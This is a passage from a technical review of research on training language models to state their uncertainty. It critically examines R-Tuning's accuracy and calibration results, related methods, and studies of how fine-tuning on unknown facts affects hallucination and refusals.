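Lucky guesses affect the split less when it is based on several answers to each question. In R-Tuning-U, the base model answers every training question ten times at a sampling temperature of 0.7, so the answers can vary. Zhang and colleagues then calculate the entropy of the ten answers, −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is each answer's share of the ten attempts. They add "I am unsure" to the half of the questions with the highest entropy and "I am sure" to the other half. Making this split doesn't require the correct answers, although the training examples still contain them.

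Another ParaRel question is what field Lee Alvin DuBridge worked in (physics). Suppose the base model answers "music" seven times, "physics" twice and "law" once. The entropy of these answers is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.80, on a scale from 0 for ten identical answers to ln 10, or about 2.30, for ten different ones. If 0.80 falls in the upper half of the ranking, the model trains on "physics" followed by "I am unsure".

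If the base model had answered "music" all ten times, the entropy would have been zero. The model would then have trained on "physics" followed by "I am sure", even though it had never given that answer.

Entropy can also rank uncertainty differently from the agreement score in the previous section. If six answers are "music" and four are "physics", agreement is 60% and entropy is 0.67. Both are lower than for the seven-two-one split, but lower agreement suggests more uncertainty, while lower entropy suggests less.

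Because the questions are divided into equal halves, a model that learns these labels perfectly will give "sure" an average probability of 50% on questions like those in training, however many of them it can answer. In the experiments, the average for in-domain questions was between 45% and 60%, while accuracy ranged from 23% to 70%. The probability of "sure" therefore can't be well calibrated on both an easy task and a hard one, and the answer probability has to correct the miscalibration.

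R-Tuning-U does take less computation than sampling agreement when the model is in use. It requires ten samples for each of the 5,575 ParaRel training questions, but only once. After training, the model produces a confidence with one answer and one short follow-up, whereas sampling agreement requires ten answers to every question a user asks.

### The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning

Zhang and colleagues compared R-Tuning-U with a system they call Vanilla-C. To build Vanilla-C, they fine-tuned the same base models on the same questions and answers, but without any words about certainty. The tuned model answered each test question ten times. Its most common answer counted as its final answer, and the share of the ten samples that gave that answer counted as its confidence. They expected this to estimate uncertainty better than R-Tuning-U, because it is measured on the test question itself,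 whereas R-Tuning-U has to generalise from the training questions.

The R-Tuning paper tests both systems on ParaRel and MMLU, with each dataset divided by subject. The models were trained on questions from about half of the subjects, then tested on other questions from those subjects (in-domain) and on questions from the remaining subjects (out-of-domain). The table also includes the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning without the vote over ten answers, taken from a different part of the paper.

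| Test | Model | Accuracy, R-Tuning-U | Accuracy, Vanilla-C | Accuracy, ordinary tuning, no vote | ECE, R-Tuning-U | ECE, Vanilla-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, in-domain | 3B | about 59–64 | 59.81 | 60.58 | 0.018 | 0.255 |
| | 7B | 65.26 | 62.68 | 63.72 | 0.057 | 0.250 |
| | 13B | 70.47 | 65.76 | 66.53 | 0.064 | 0.228 |
| ParaRel, out-of-domain | 3B | 38.39 | 37.66 | 38.68 | 0.054 | 0.291 |
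| | 7B | 42.97 | 42.12 | 43.38 | 0.132 | 0.271 |
| | 13B | 48.40 | 40.77 | 41.82 | 0.124 | 0.258 |
| MMLU, in-domain | 3B | 23.25 | 25.54 | 21.12 | 0.212 | 0.246 |
| | 7B | 41.86 | 34.65 | 33.25 | 0.092 | 0.243 |
| | 13B | 41.90 | 39.57 | 42.97 | 0.120 | 0.239 |
| MMLU, out-of-domain | 3B | 25.01 | 23.81 | 23.93 | 0.172 | 0.258 |
| | 7B | 45.88 | 42.66 | 38.56 | 0.093 | 0.209 |
| | 13B | 51.74 | 50.38 | 51.19 | 0.078 | 0.200 |

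The range in the top row is an estimate. With a mean confidence of 61.5% and an ECE of 0.018, accuracy must be within about two points of 61.5%. A gain over Vanilla-C in that row is likely but not certain.

R-Tuning-U has a lower ECE than Vanilla-C in all 12 cases, ranging from 0.018 to 0.212 compared with 0.200 to 0.291. It is also more accurate in ten of the 11 cases with exact accuracies, and its average gain across all 11 is 2.7 percentage points. These accuracies appear to cover every test question, so the gain does not seem to come from declining to answer hard ones. They are close to the accuracies of ordinary fine-tuning and far below the 83% to 87% that R-Tuning-R reaches on the in-domain ParaRel questions it answers.

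This is the best evidence that learning uncertainty improves answers. Both models were trained on the same questions and correct answers, so R-Tuning-U had no extra facts to learn from. It also answered each question only once, while Vanilla-C's answer was chosen by a vote among ten attempts. Zhang and colleagues suggest that predicting uncertainty changes the model's internal representations in a way that helps with easier questions.

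### How solid the accuracy gain is

R-Tuning-U is less accurate in only one case, OpenLLaMA-3B on MMLU, where both systems score about 25%, the level of random guessing. That loss means little, and so does the same model's small gain on out-of-domain MMLU. R-Tuning-U is ahead in the other nine cases.

Some of those leads are small enough to be chance. The test sets contain between 2,439 and 13,974 questions. A rough calculation that treats the two systems' errors as independent puts five of the ten leads at more than twice their standard error. These five are LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B on in-domain ParaRel, LLaMA-13B on out-of-domain ParaRel, and LLaMA-7B on both parts of MMLU. The calculation accounts only for variation due to the choice of test questions. Fine-tuning the same model again with the examples in a different order can also change its accuracy, and Zhang and colleagues do not report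 how much accuracy varies between runs.

Vanilla-C is also a slightly weak baseline on ParaRel, where voting over ten answers made the ordinary model about one point less accurate in all six cases. Compared with the ordinary model without voting, R-Tuning-U is more accurate in eight of the 11 cases rather than ten. The average gain is still 2.7 points, but three cases account for three quarters of the total gain: LLaMA-7B on both parts of MMLU, with 8.6 and 7.3 points, and LLaMA-13B on out-of-domain ParaRel, with 6.6. In the other eight, the difference ranges from −1.1 to +3.9 points. This pattern could come from a real effect that depends strongly on the model and the task, or from a few unlucky runs of ordinary fine-tuning.

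Even if the gain is real, something other than learning uncertainty may have caused it. The R-Tuning examples are longer than the ordinary ones, and the loss is an average over tokens. If an answer takes three tokens and the uncertainty expression takes three more, each answer token counts for a sixth of the loss on that example instead of a third. Training on the answers may then change the model less, which could by itself help it keep what it learned in pretraining.

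Researchers could separate these explanations by training a control model on the same examples, with "I am sure" and "I am unsure" assigned at random. If that model also beat ordinary fine-tuning, the benefit would come from the format of the examples. Zhang and colleagues report no such control.

### How solid the calibration gain is

The difference in ECE is larger and more consistent than the difference in accuracy, but Vanilla-C measures confidence by the agreement between ten samples, while R-Tuning-U combines two token probabilities. Zhang and colleagues do not report the ECE of the ordinary model's answer probabilities. The comparison therefore changes both the training and the measure of confidence, and either could account for part of the improvement.

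Vanilla-C's confidence also depends on the sampling temperature. At a temperature of zero, all ten answers would be identical, and the system would be 100% confident in everything. A higher temperature would produce more disagreement and lower confidence, so raising it alone could reduce the system's overconfidence.

Mean confidence and accuracy reveal what kind of error remains. On in-domain MMLU, R-Tuning-U with LLaMA-7B has a mean confidence of 51.06% and an accuracy of 41.86%. The difference is 9.2 points, and ECE is also 0.092. In all 11 cases with exact figures, ECE and this difference agree to within half a point. (In four ParaRel cases, ECE is a few tenths of a point smaller than the difference, which an exact calculation doesn't allow, so the figures may come from slightly different runs or use the centres of the bins.)

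Because ECE is so close to the overall difference between average confidence and accuracy, R-Tuning-U must have been overconfident, or at best well calibrated, in practically every confidence band. Lowering all its confidence values might remove most of the calibration error without further training. The remaining error would depend on how much the overconfidence varies between bands, which can't be determined from the averages.

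Vanilla-C has a different kind of error. With LLaMA-7B on in-domain ParaRel, its mean confidence exceeds its accuracy by 14.7 points, but its ECE is 25.0 points. The ECE is larger because Vanilla-C was overconfident on most answers but underconfident on some, and subtracting a constant can't correct both. Across the 12 cases, its ECE exceeds the overall difference between confidence and accuracy by 4 to 10 points. R-Tuning-U's calibration advantage therefore involves more than lowering confidence across the board, at least compared with sampling agreement.

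### How well each system ranks its answers

Zhang and colleagues also report average precision (AP) for the ordinary model's answer probabilities, so AP allows a comparison with them. This table averages their results over the three models.

| AP, average of three models | R-Tuning-U, combined confidence | Ordinary tuning, answer probability | Vanilla-C, agreement | Vanilla-U, "sure" alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
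| ParaRel, in-domain | 94.4 | 93.4 | 88.6 | 76.6 |
| ParaRel, out-of-domain | 76.4 | 70.2 | 68.9 | 48.8 |
| MMLU, in-domain | 51.8 | 44.8 | 43.8 | 41.9 |
| MMLU, out-of-domain | 55.3 | 53.3 | 52.0 | 44.1 |

On in-domain ParaRel, R-Tuning-U appears to lead ordinary fine-tuning by five to six points of average precision (AP) when the ordinary model ranks its answers by sampling agreement. Ranking them by probability instead removes most of that lead. The ordinary models then reach an AP of 92.89 to 94.00, against 93.33 to 95.39 for R-Tuning-U. The ordinary models' accuracy barely changes between the two set-ups, so most of their gain in AP comes from better ranking. Agreement over ten samples can take only ten values, which leaves many answers tied.

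R-Tuning-U beats Vanilla-C in all 12 cases and beats ordinary fine-tuning with answer probabilities in ten. Its lead over the second method averages 4.1 points, but is 9.4 for LLaMA-13B and only 1.4 for the two smaller models. Zhang and colleagues take the larger lead on the larger model as a sign that R-Tuning scales well.

Much of that growth comes from a decline in the AP of the ordinarily fine-tuned models. On out-of-domain ParaRel, it falls from 78.08 with LLaMA-7B to 64.12 with LLaMA-13B. On in-domain MMLU, it falls from 58.16 to 51.93, even though accuracy rises by almost ten points. The larger model's answer probabilities evidently ranked its answers badly in these runs. One model of each size is not enough to tell whether this is a trend with size or an accident of one training run.

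The last column of the table shows a hybrid system, Vanilla-U, which keeps Vanilla-C's answers but ranks them by R-Tuning-U's probability of "sure". Since the answers are the same, any difference in AP between Vanilla-U and Vanilla-C comes from the ranking. Vanilla-C's ranking by agreement was better in ten of the 12 cases, and it led by 10 to 15 points on in-domain ParaRel.

This result conflicts with one of Zhang and colleagues' conclusions, that a model estimates uncertainty better after learning it in training than by sampling at test time. The learned word alone was usually the worse estimate. R-Tuning-U's high AP depends on a confidence score that also includes the answer probability, which ranked answers well on ParaRel without any uncertainty training. But the hybrid may be somewhat unfair to R-Tuning-U, because the tuned model has to judge answers that another model wrote.

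The average probability of "sure" also suggests that the model's confidence depends more on the question than on the answer. With LLaMA-7B on in-domain MMLU, R-Tuning-U's accuracy was 7.2 points higher than Vanilla-C's. Yet it gave "sure" an average probability of 50.97% after its own answers and 50.95% after Vanilla-C's. The average was higher after its own answers in all 12 cases, which Zhang and colleagues consider consistent with their better accuracy, but never by more than 1.8 points. The two systems often give the same answer, which keeps the averages close. Even so, if the probability of "sure" fell sharply after wrong answers, the averages should have differed more, because Vanilla-C gave so many more wrong answers.

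Another check in the R-Tuning paper supports the idea that the method teaches a model to recognise hard questions. GPT-3.5-turbo answered each training question five times. In 13 of 15 combinations of model and dataset, its answers varied more on the uncertain set, which contains the questions the smaller model had got wrong, than on the certain set. The labels therefore mark questions that are also hard for a quite different model, and a model can learn to recognise such questions from their wording or subject.

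### Training on several datasets, and questions without answers

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained each model on a mixture of five datasets. They used the original version of R-Tuning, which splits the questions using an answer key. Besides ParaRel and MMLU, the mixture contained HotpotQA, in which the model combines facts from supplied passages, and WiCE and FEVER, in which it decides whether evidence supports a claim. They used a sixth dataset, HaluEval-QA, as the out-of-domain test. They again measured AP, using answer probabilities as the ordinary model's confidence.

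R-Tuning had the better average for every model, with 61.09 against 58.24 for OpenLLaMA-3B, 69.11 against 68.94 for LLaMA-7B and 76.03 against 71.71 for LLaMA-13B. The near-tie for LLaMA-7B conceals large differences in both directions:

| LLaMA-7B, AP | R-Tuning | Ordinary tuning |
|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 77.45 | 77.91 |
| MMLU | 54.19 | 63.88 |
| WiCE | 55.02 | 65.47 |
| HotpotQA | 57.57 | 41.92 |
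| FEVER | 93.30 | 88.24 |
| HaluEval-QA | 77.17 | 76.22 |

R-Tuning gains 16 points on HotpotQA and five on FEVER, but losses of about ten points each on MMLU and WiCE almost cancel those gains. Over the three models and six datasets, R-Tuning leads in 12 of 18 cases. HotpotQA contributes more to the average than any other dataset. Without it, R-Tuning's lead shrinks to 1.3 points for OpenLLaMA-3B and 2.5 for LLaMA-13B, and R-Tuning trails by 2.9 points for LLaMA-7B. Because AP depends on both accuracy and discrimination, it is unclear from these figures whether the HotpotQA gain comes from better answers or a better ranking.

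The results from the mixture also weaken the apparent trend with size. LLaMA-13B with ordinary fine-tuning did very badly on in-domain MMLU when trained on MMLU alone, but after training on the mixture it scored 74.95 on MMLU, slightly ahead of R-Tuning's 73.81.

R-Tuning's clearest success is on questions that have no correct answer. One test set asks about invented things, such as the lifespan of a creature called Leogoteo, and another asks for explanations of impossible events, such as mice catching cats. Across three such sets, R-Tuning models refused between 87% and 99% of the questions, while ordinary models refused between 1% and 35%, even though their prompt gave them the option. These results can't support the claim about accuracy, because the questions have no right answers and a model that refused all of them would score 100%.

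### Reproductions and related methods

The only reproduction with reported numbers comes from a PhD course at the Politecnico di Milano and has not been peer-reviewed. Wang and Scappatura (2025), in *Instructing Large Language Models to say "I don't know"*, repeated the original R-Tuning experiment with OpenLLaMA-3B and added a newer model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. They used a single consumer graphics card and QLoRA, a low-memory form of fine-tuning that compresses the model's weights to four bits each and trains only small added matrices. They report only AP.

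| AP in the reproduction | Model | R-Tuning | Ordinary tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, in-domain | OpenLLaMA-3B | 91.12 | 81.11 |
| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 90.62 | 63.86 |
| ParaRel, out-of-domain | OpenLLaMA-3B | 61.16 | 60.32 |
| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 66.11 | 35.24 |
| MMLU, in-domain | OpenLLaMA-3B | 32.44 | 23.59 |
| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 64.54 | 80.28 |
| MMLU, out-of-domain | OpenLLaMA-3B | 26.63 | 25.38 |
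| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 65.41 | 80.24 |

Wang and Scappatura's OpenLLaMA-3B results match the original ones in the direction of the effect but not its size, though they conclude that the two sets of results match closely. On in-domain ParaRel, R-Tuning beats the ordinary model by ten points in the reproduction and by 0.3 in the original. Most of that change comes from the ordinary model, which scores 81.11 in the reproduction and 92.89 in the original. Training with less compute may have left it weaker.

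On Qwen, R-Tuning gains about 30 points on ParaRel but loses about 15 on MMLU. Ordinary fine-tuning already ranked this model's multiple-choice answers well, and adding a learned "sure" to the confidence may have made the ranking worse. The MMLU scores also aren't comparable with the original ones, because when a model's answer contained none of the four options, Wang and Scappatura used the option to which it gave the highest probability. They didn't repeat the comparison of R-Tuning-U with Vanilla-C, so their work doesn't test the accuracy claim.

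Other researchers have applied the idea to questions that a model must answer from a supplied text. Li, Tang and Yang (2025), in *Know the Unknown*, found that models rarely respond that the text doesn't contain the answer, and suggest that this is because training on existing instruction datasets rewards producing an answer. Their method, US-Tuning, first trains the model to recognise questions it can't answer from the information it has, then trains it further with specially designed prompts to strengthen its ability to follow instructions.

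Li and colleagues report that their version of Llama2-7B gave fewer incorrect answers, improved by up to 34.7% on questions beyond its knowledge, and outperformed GPT-4 by 4.2% overall. When the text doesn't answer a question, the right response is to decline, so the largest gain reflects better refusals. That gain is consistent with R-Tuning's success on unanswerable questions but adds little evidence that a model finds more right answers.

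Kapoor et al. (2024) addressed the gap in R-Tuning's training examples by fine-tuning models on both correct and incorrect answers, labelled as such. This lets the confidence depend on the answer as well as the question. About a thousand labelled examples were enough to outperform their baseline methods, and the resulting uncertainty estimates generalised well. They present the method as a way to estimate uncertainty rather than to improve answers.

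Results from a later method are evidence against a general improvement in accuracy. *ConfTuner* (2025) trains models to express their confidence in words or numbers and compares their accuracy before and after on five question sets. When trained to give confidence as a percentage, a LLaMA model became less accurate on all five sets and a Qwen model on four, with losses of 0.4 to 4.4 points. Qwen gained 1.4 points on the remaining set, TruthfulQA. On HotpotQA, the set used for training, accuracy fell from 36.2% to 33.2% for LLaMA and from 29.0% to 28.6% for Qwen.

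Two other confidence-training methods in the same comparison, SaySelf and LACIE, also mostly lowered accuracy. SaySelf always changed it by less than three points with these two models, but LACIE cut LLaMA's accuracy on HotpotQA from 36.2% to 18.5%. These comparisons use the model before confidence training as the baseline, whereas Zhang and colleagues used a model fine-tuned on the same answers. A method can therefore be less accurate than the original model but more accurate than the fine-tuned one, if ordinary fine-tuning lowers accuracy more.

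## How learning uncertainty might change a model's answers

R-Tuning-U's accuracy gain would be easier to believe if researchers knew how training a model on uncertainty could change the answers themselves. They have proposed several mechanisms, which differ in the questions they should help with and the training methods they could apply to.

### Confidence in the hidden states

Zhang and colleagues suggest that R-Tuning helps a model answer easier questions because learning to express confidence changes the hidden states it also uses to answer. Hidden states are lists of numbers that a transformer, the type of network behind these models, computes for every token it reads or writes. The network predicts each new token from the states so far. At the end of an R-Tuning example, it predicts "sure" or "unsure" from the states it computed for the question and the answer, so training adjusts those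 states to carry information about confidence.

This explanation is offered as a hypothesis. The experiments cited in its support measure only the model's outputs, and the hypothesis was meant to explain results like these, so the experiments give it little independent support.

If this explanation is correct, the gain over ordinary fine-tuning should be largest on questions the base model already tends to get right, which is easy to check. A gain that came mostly from questions the base model always gets wrong would be evidence against the explanation.

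A more direct test would train a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's hidden states at the end of a question to predict whether its answer will be right. To show an effect of R-Tuning, the probe would have to predict better on the R-Tuning model than on an ordinarily tuned one, because hidden states carry some of this information even without uncertainty training. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, built a classifier on the internal states of ordinary models to detect false statements.

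Even a better probe would show only that the information is present. A researcher could test whether the model uses it by ablating the pattern the probe relies on while the model answers. If it does, accuracy should fall to about the level of ordinary fine-tuning, while removing a random pattern of the same size should have little effect. A researcher could also teach the uncertainty expression with a separate set of weights and switch them off while the model answers. If the accuracy gain remained, something else would have to be causing it, perhaps the longer training examples.

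### Checking doubtful solutions

A model that writes out its working can improve an answer by noticing a doubtful step and redoing it. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) report in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* that models do this more often after training on confidence alone. In their method, confidence-supervised fine-tuning, the model first writes ten solutions to each training question. A program compares the final answers with the answer key, and the share that are correct becomes the confidence label.

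Each training text contains a solution, its answer, a request for a confidence score, and the label. The loss covers only the tokens of the confidence statement, so the training never directly rewards a correct answer or a particular way of reasoning. The label is the success rate for the question, so even a wrong solution to a question with a 60% success rate has the label 60.

Jang and colleagues trained two small instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, on about 750 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. They tested the models on other GSM8K problems and on two datasets not used in training, MATH-500 (harder mathematics problems) and ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions). The table compares the original models with the trained ones.

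| Test | Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Average length, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama | 68.7% → 71.3% | 0.207 → 0.057 | 0.255 → 0.145 | 0.51 → 0.81 | 227 → 289 |
| | Qwen | 67.9% → 69.6% | 0.193 → 0.055 | 0.292 → 0.229 | 0.50 → 0.68 | 250 → 292 |
| MATH-500 | Llama | 41.2% → 56.6% | 0.473 → 0.178 | 0.480 → 0.306 | 0.50 → 0.63 | 417 → 559 |
| | Qwen | 55.0% → 56.4% | 0.379 → 0.259 | 0.298 → 0.263 | 0.60 → 0.60 | 445 → 478 |
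| ARC-Challenge | Llama | 65.4% → 69.5% | 0.225 → 0.065 | 0.274 → 0.185 | 0.54 → 0.73 | 211 → 293 |
| | Qwen | 52.1% → 56.8% | 0.166 → 0.111 | 0.268 → 0.258 | 0.54 → 0.62 | 106 → 115 |

Accuracy and ECE improved in all six cases. In a rough calculation that treats the errors before and after training as independent, three of the accuracy gains are more than twice their standard error: Llama's on MATH-500 and both models' on ARC-Challenge. The original Qwen model's Brier score on MATH-500 is probably a mistake, because a model with that accuracy and an ECE of 0.379 due to overconfidence would score at least 0.318.

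Llama's gain of 15 points on MATH-500 is far larger than the others, and nearly six times its gain on the kind of problem it trained on. The original model may have scored low on this test for a reason unrelated to confidence, such as failing to put its answers in the required format. Jang and colleagues do not report how often it made that formatting error. Excluding this result, the average gain is 2.9 points.

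Because the loss excludes the answers, any real change in them must be a side effect of learning to state confidence. The result therefore gives some support to the first step of Zhang and colleagues' hypothesis, that this kind of training can affect the answers through shared weights.

GPT-4.1, acting as a judge, found explicit self-checking in 20% of the trained Llama model's GSM8K solutions, compared with less than 1.5% of the original model's. When the trained model stated a confidence of 0, its solutions were nearly five times as long as the original model's. Its high-confidence solutions tended to be short. Low-confidence solutions were also longer on MATH-500 and ARC-Challenge. However, length is weak evidence of checking, because hard problems usually need longer solutions regardless of training.

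It is also unclear whether low confidence causes the checks. The model states its confidence after solving the problem, so the stated number can't have prompted checks earlier in the text. A long, hesitant solution might instead lead the model to state a low number. To test this, Jang and colleagues asked for the confidence before the solution, and found it about as well calibrated as confidence stated afterwards. The model can evidently estimate its chances without relying on hesitation in its solution, but this doesn't show that the estimate causes the checking.

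The most informative control replaced the confidence labels with random ones. On GSM8K, the Llama model trained this way was 2.14 points less accurate than the one trained on true labels, and its solutions were 49 tokens shorter. True labels had raised accuracy by 2.66 points and length by 62 tokens, so about four fifths of each increase disappeared when the labels were random. But with about 1,320 test questions, a difference of 2.14 points is only slightly larger than its standard error, so the experiment needs repeating.

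Random labels raised ECE by only 0.05, to about 0.11, which is roughly half the original model's 0.21. The model therefore got two thirds of the improvement in ECE just by learning to write something other than very high confidence, without needing to know which questions were hard.

Another control put the confidence statement before the reasoning during training. Accuracy fell below the original model's, and fell sharply unless a penalty kept the reasoning and answers close to what the original model would have written. If awareness of doubt leads to more careful work, stating the doubt first should have helped. With the confidence statement at the end, the model did well without any penalty. Jang and colleagues suggest that a model which states its confidence first may learn to make its answers match that confidence, and reason worse as a result.

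The longer solutions may also account for some of the improvement, because extra working can improve answers by itself. Llama's solutions grew by 27% to 39%, and Qwen's by 7% to 17%. A fair comparison would tell the original models to check their work and allow them the same number of tokens, but Jang and colleagues do not report one. Length can't easily explain everything, though, since Qwen gained almost five points on ARC-Challenge with only nine more tokens per answer.

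Users can also use a model's stated confidence to decide when to ask it for another attempt. In a separate experiment, Jang and colleagues asked for confidence first and, when it was 30 or lower, told the model to try a different approach. This applied to 226 GSM8K questions, and the reported gains amount to about 106 more right answers, or eight percentage points over the whole test. Part of the gain may come simply from making a second attempt, since the experiment included no comparison with repeating the original prompt.

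None of this can explain R-Tuning's results. Its models answer in a few words and then state their certainty, so they have no chance to check a doubtful step.

### Less practice at asserting unknown facts

If fine-tuning on facts a model lacks teaches it to guess, as Zhang and colleagues argue, training on uncertainty might improve its answers by giving it less practice at guessing. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of training on unknown facts, using short factual questions and a base model from Google's PaLM 2 family. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered its question correctly in 170 attempts, with varied example questions in the prompt. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized datasets with different shares of unknown facts.

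The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Performance usually peaked after five to ten passes through the training set, when the model had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. At that point, removing the unknown facts from the training set made almost no difference to performance. After 50 passes, the model had memorised everything, and the unknown facts clearly lowered performance. When the training set contained only unknown facts, accuracy on test questions that the base model had reliably answered fell from 95.6% at the peak to 55.8% after 50 passes.

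Gekhman and colleagues also fitted a linear equation to accuracy on the test questions across all their training runs:

Accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned ÷ training set size) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned ÷ training set size)

If half of the training set is unknown to the model, learning all the unknown facts should lower accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about four points. The model's accuracy fell by 4.2 points between its peak and the fiftieth pass. Accuracy also fell on types of question absent from the training set, but the effect was smaller, with a coefficient of 3.0 instead of 8.3. A model that learns where unfamiliar places are can therefore get worse at saying who founded a familiar company. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that the model probably learns a general tendency to give answers it has no knowledge to support.

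They then replaced the answers to the unknown questions with "I don't know". The last column below multiplies the two before it.

| Training answers for unknown facts | Passes | Questions answered | Accuracy on those answered | Accuracy on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 5–10 | 100% | 43.0% | 43.0% |
| Correct answer | 50 | 100% | 38.8% | 38.8% |
| "I don't know" | 5–10 | 58.7% | 61.8% | 36.3% |
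| "I don't know" | 50 | 55.6% | 61.8% | 34.4% |

The new labels kept accuracy stable on the questions the model chose to answer. But over all questions, the model that learned to say "I don't know" was always less accurate, because it declined some questions it could have answered correctly.

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) propose that when a model can't connect an unfamiliar question with its answer, it can still lower the training loss by learning what answers to unfamiliar questions generally look like. It then gives this "blind guess" whenever a new question is unfamiliar.

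Researchers tested how training affects a model's answers to unfamiliar questions by changing only the answers to unfamiliar questions in the training data. In one multiple-choice experiment with Llama 2 7B, the correct answer to these questions was B half the time and C the other half. The less familiar a test question was, the closer the model's predictions were to an even split between B and C. In another experiment, the researchers labelled the unfamiliar training questions "I don't know", and the model gave that reply more often as test questions became less familiar. When they instead gave the same number of "I don't know" labels to randomly chosen questions, the model's refusals did not depend on familiarity.

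Kang and colleagues found the same pattern in reinforcement learning. With a reward of 2 for a right answer, −3 for a wrong one and −3 for abstaining, the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. When they raised the reward for abstaining to 0, it increasingly abstained. At 0, guessing has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the chance of being right exceeds 60%.

Under this account, R-Tuning should improve a model's confidence statements but not reduce guessing. Its main method keeps the correct answers to unknown questions in the training data, so the model should learn to answer unfamiliar questions with a plausible guess followed by "I am unsure". The explanation that the model gets less practice at asserting unknown facts fits R-Tuning-R better, because that variant removes those answers.

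The number of training passes also makes this an unlikely explanation for R-Tuning's accuracy gain. Zhang and colleagues trained their models for a single pass through the data, whereas the damage in Gekhman and colleagues' experiments appeared mostly after five to ten passes. The two studies used different models and training settings, but there may have been little damage for R-Tuning to prevent.

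### Habit or interference

Later researchers have questioned whether a learned habit causes the damage to known facts. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the basic finding with newer models. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Its accuracy on other facts it had known before training peaked at 93%, then fell to 78%. When they trained it only on known facts, accuracy stayed near 96%.

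They then taught the model which countries invented places belong to. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", made from parts of Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". With a million invented places, realistic names lowered accuracy on known facts by 39 points from its peak, while random identifiers lowered it by no more than four. A habit of asserting unknown facts would not explain this difference, because both kinds of name should then have done equal damage.

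In between, the damage grew with the similarity of the names. Kaplan and colleagues measured how closely the base model's hidden states for each kind of invented name resembled those for real cities, on a scale where 1 means pointing in the same direction. They trained on 10,000 facts of each kind:

| Kind of name | Similarity to real cities | Loss of accuracy on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
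| Name with two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name with one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic name | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Their explanation is interference between facts stored in the same weights. In a simplified model of memory, learning a new fact changes the scores of possible answers to an old question by roughly:

change in score = learning rate × push towards the new answer × overlap between the two subjects

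Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece, because the model represents the two names similarly. Training on the random identifier gives the same push, but the identifier's representation overlaps much less with Milan's, so the answer for Milan changes less. The model still places Milan in Italy if Italy led Greece by a wide enough margin before training, so it loses weakly held facts first.

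An experiment by Kaplan and colleagues supports this explanation. They trained the model briefly on known facts, saved a copy, and then penalised the model when its later predictions drifted from the copy's. The model still learned to assert the unknown facts almost as well as before, but its accuracy on old facts fell only about two points from its peak, instead of 15. If practice at asserting unknown facts were the main cause of the drop, the penalty should not have prevented most of it.

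The experiment doesn't fully rule out habit as an explanation. Random identifiers look nothing like the places in the test questions, so a model could learn to assert answers about identifiers without carrying the habit over to real names. Kaplan and colleagues also count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model could answer the question before training, whereas Kang and colleagues studied questions the model could not answer well to begin with. Interference may explain why models lose facts they knew, and the learned default may explain what they write about things they never knew.

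Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found a change inside the model that could contribute to both. They invented 3,000 people, taught Qwen2.5-1.5B the details of 2,000 of them, and left the other 1,000 unknown. When they fine-tuned the model on unknown facts of one type, such as people's university subjects, its accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half. The model also gave less weight to the person's name when answering. A model that gives the name less weight has to rely more on the rest of the question, as it would in a blind guess.

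Dang and colleagues tested whether the shift in attention caused the errors by adding a penalty that kept the output of the model's attention layers close to what it was before training. This substantially reduced the errors on facts of the same type and on real-world questions. However, attention to names fell further on the real-world questions even though accuracy improved, so the link isn't simple. The errors spread mainly to questions with similar wording. On rewritten tasks, accuracy fell by 17 to 19 points when the wording stayed similar and by 6 to 7 points when it didn't. Changing the meaning made little difference.

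These studies use short questions, but Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tested the effect of unknown facts in longer answers. They split ordinary instruction-tuning answers into claims and checked whether the base model, Qwen3-4B, could recall each one when asked in several ways. They then built three training sets in which the model could recall all, half or none of the claims that required factual knowledge. Each set had 1,777 answers and 302 refusals.

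| Known claims in training | Supported claims, 500 biographies | Share of claims supported | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2,679 | 51.8% | 214 |
| 50% | 4,268 | 39.5% | 13 |
| 0% | 3,680 | 39.1% | 4 |

The model trained only on known claims made a smaller share of false claims, but also far fewer true ones, mostly because it refused so often. A second test, on a wider range of subjects, showed a milder version of the same tradeoff. Raising the share of known claims in the training data from none to half made almost no difference to the share of the model's claims that were supported, so the benefit did not grow steadily. The answers with only known claims were also longer on average, which Becker and colleagues could not control for.

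The refusals fit Kang and colleagues' account well. All three models trained on the same number of refusals, but only one refused often. The answers in its training set no longer contained unfamiliar claims, so refusals were the main example of how to respond to an unfamiliar subject. Becker and colleagues also found that when the model trained with their full method refused, the question was almost always about a person or thing that an ordinarily tuned model made false claims about, though it sometimes refused questions about well-known subjects too.

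Interference could cause some of these unnecessary refusals. If a model learns to say "I don't know" about an unfamiliar town, the same overlap that makes it more likely to place Milan in Greece should also make it more likely to refuse questions about familiar towns. No experiment described here tests this prediction, but it would explain why replacing unknown answers with "I don't know" makes a model more accurate when it answers and less accurate over all questions.

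### Giving noisy examples less weight

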